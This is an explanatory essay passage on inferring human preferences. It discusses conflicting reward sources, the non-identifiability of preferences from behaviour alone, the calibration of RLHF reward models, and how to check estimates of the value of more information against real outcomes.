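Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study a case where two sources imply different reward functions. Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but keep giving in to temptation. At least one of the methods used to infer her reward is confidently wrong.

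Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from the two sources, which can give strange results when one of them is wrong. Suppose the system starts with equal probabilities for three hypotheses. From her words alone, it would assign 94.9% to "toast", 0.1% to "cake" and 5% to "a bit of both". From her behaviour alone, it would assign 0.1% to "toast", 94.9% to "cake" and 5% to "a bit of both". Using both sources, it would assign 57% to "a bit of both", although that hypothesis was unlikely given either source alone.

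Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer a broader distribution that allows for both readings. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates a mixture of the behaviours that the two reward functions would produce, infers one reward function that would explain the mixture, and repeats this with different mixtures. Both behaviours get similar weight on average, even if one source uses much larger numbers. This partly avoids the scale problem, but it discards any information in those numbers about how much Alice cares. In a simulated kitchen, the method was among the best at stopping a large reward for toast from overwhelming a small one for cake, though the agent sometimes did nothing at all.

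The choice of method can change the estimated loss. In another of their examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually preferred cheaper ones. Four flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9, and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. Her statement is taken to mean a weight of 9 on each hour and 1 on each dollar, and her past choices to mean the opposite. With even odds on the two, the best compromise is the $2 flight and the EVPI is 17. If a third of the probability goes to a hypothesis that weights both at 5, the best compromise stays the same but the EVPI falls to 11.3. Neither her statement nor her past choices show which distribution to use.

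Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that no method they tried satisfied all their requirements. A distribution that keeps every mixture of the two sources' opinions is more likely to include the truth, but it gives the agent less guidance even where the sources agree.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't settle preferences

Whether Alice's cake shows a preference or a weakness depends on how she turns preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call this process a planner, which takes a reward function and produces behaviour, including any biases. They point out that any behaviour fits any reward function if the planner can be anything, so an observer cannot identify someone's reward from their behaviour without assumptions about their planner.

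Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the odd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program already contains the person's behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. A few more lines can turn that behaviour into a trivial explanation, such as a reward for doing exactly what the person does and a planner that always takes the immediate reward. Trivial explanations are therefore nearly as short as the shortest possible one.

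Reversing both the preferences and the way of choosing in an explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. Suppose someone always goes to the quiet place. They may want quiet and choose well, or want a lively evening and always choose the worst option. If an assistant gives these explanations equal probability, watching a thousand more dinners won't change those probabilities, because both explanations predict the same choices. The assistant's EVPI stays at 3 for every dinner, and the value of another observation is zero. Asking doesn't help if the person reverses their answers too.

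Part of this argument depends on judgement. Program length varies with the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" one. They only conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than the trivial ones. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is still a problem, because it is about as short as the sensible one.

They also apply a theorem on corrupted rewards from Everitt and colleagues (2017). If every reward function is possible, then for any policy, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. With three restaurants that could each be worth anything from 0 to 10, any fixed booking could lose 10, and choosing at random could still lose 6.7 on average.

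People infer each other's preferences, often with similar results, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. An assistant that treats answers as 80% reliable makes an assumption of this kind. Its EVPI is valid only if the assumption is true, and its posterior doesn't include the possibility that the assumption is false.

### Are learned reward models calibrated?

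Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the logistic model of choice, which they call the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model scores each answer, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that a single score doesn't show how uncertain it is. The usual training method also gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, which makes calibration worse.

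According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to measure uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models with different random starting points or data, and measure how much they disagree. Other researchers calculate an approximate posterior for one model. Some models instead predict the noise in people's answers, which is different from the model's uncertainty about their preferences. If people answer at random about two equally good restaurants, the noise is high, but knowing more would not improve the booking.

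Researchers often summarise calibration by the expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated confidence and average the gap between that confidence and the proportion that are correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured this for reward models on RewardBench2, a benchmark where a model picks the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to score higher on the benchmark's leaderboard, but a high score doesn't guarantee trustworthy probabilities.

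*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) tested a Bayesian method on models that score the individual steps of a solution. It trained an ensemble on 80% of a dataset and a second network on the other 20% to turn the ensemble's scores into beliefs. The labels for that 20% came from 16 simulated attempts per example by a language model, not from people's preferences. The method's average calibration error was 0.126, compared with 0.187 for the best alternative. Three standard methods that adjust a finished model's probabilities did worse on most measures.

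An error of 0.126 can still make the estimated loss much too low. If the restaurant assistant is 90% sure of "quiet" when the correct probability is 77.4%, it reports an EVPI of 1, but its expected loss is 2.26.

An ensemble can also be calibrated to differences between people's preferences instead of the agent's uncertainty. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds ensembles in which the share of reward models that prefer an answer roughly matches the share of people who do. If 60% of a group want a quiet evening and 40% a lively one, such an ensemble would be split 60 to 40. The EVPI depends on what that split represents. It is 3 if the assistant is booking for one unknown member of the group, but zero if it is booking one table for everybody, because the split already fully describes the group's preferences.

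A low average error on a fixed dataset does not ensure a low loss once an agent starts choosing. Suppose a reward model values 999 restaurants correctly, all at 9 or less, and rates one worthless restaurant at 10. Its average error is only 0.01, but an agent that picks the highest score will book the worthless restaurant and lose up to 9. An ensemble helps only if its members disagree about that restaurant. If they all learned the same mistake from the same data, the estimated EVPI will be close to zero.

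### Tasks where someone can check the result

Estimating the loss is most likely to work when the options are few, the outcome has an agreed unit, and someone can later find out what each option was worth. Molecular design comes close to meeting these conditions. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of language models, each of which implies its own reward function, and tests it on three molecular design tasks with known scoring rules. To check the uncertainty estimates, it compares the ensemble's disagreement about a reward with its actual error, and finds a correlation between 47% and 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble could reach at most 57.7%, because the size of each error is partly random.

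This suggests that the ensemble's variance is a fairly good indicator of where its predictions are likely to be wrong. But the correlation would be the same if every variance were a hundred times too small, so it doesn't show that the variances are the right size. An EVPI estimate requires them to be the right size as well as in the right order.

A more direct test is to compare predicted and actual losses. For each of 2,000 past cases, the system gives its probabilities, choice and EVPI, and someone then works out how much better the best option would have been. If the restaurant assistant reports an EVPI of 0.1 every time and each wrong booking loses 10, it should make about 20 wrong bookings. An assistant that is right only 60% of the time would make about 800. Even a true error rate of 2%, or about 40 wrong bookings, would probably stand out from the predicted 20.

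Because this test uses the options that the system picks, it also catches errors like the one worthless restaurant, which a dataset average would hide. But it requires knowing the value of the options that the system rejected. A scoring program can evaluate every molecule on a list, but a patient receives one treatment, and nobody sees how the others would have worked. The test results also no longer apply if further training changes which options the system picks.
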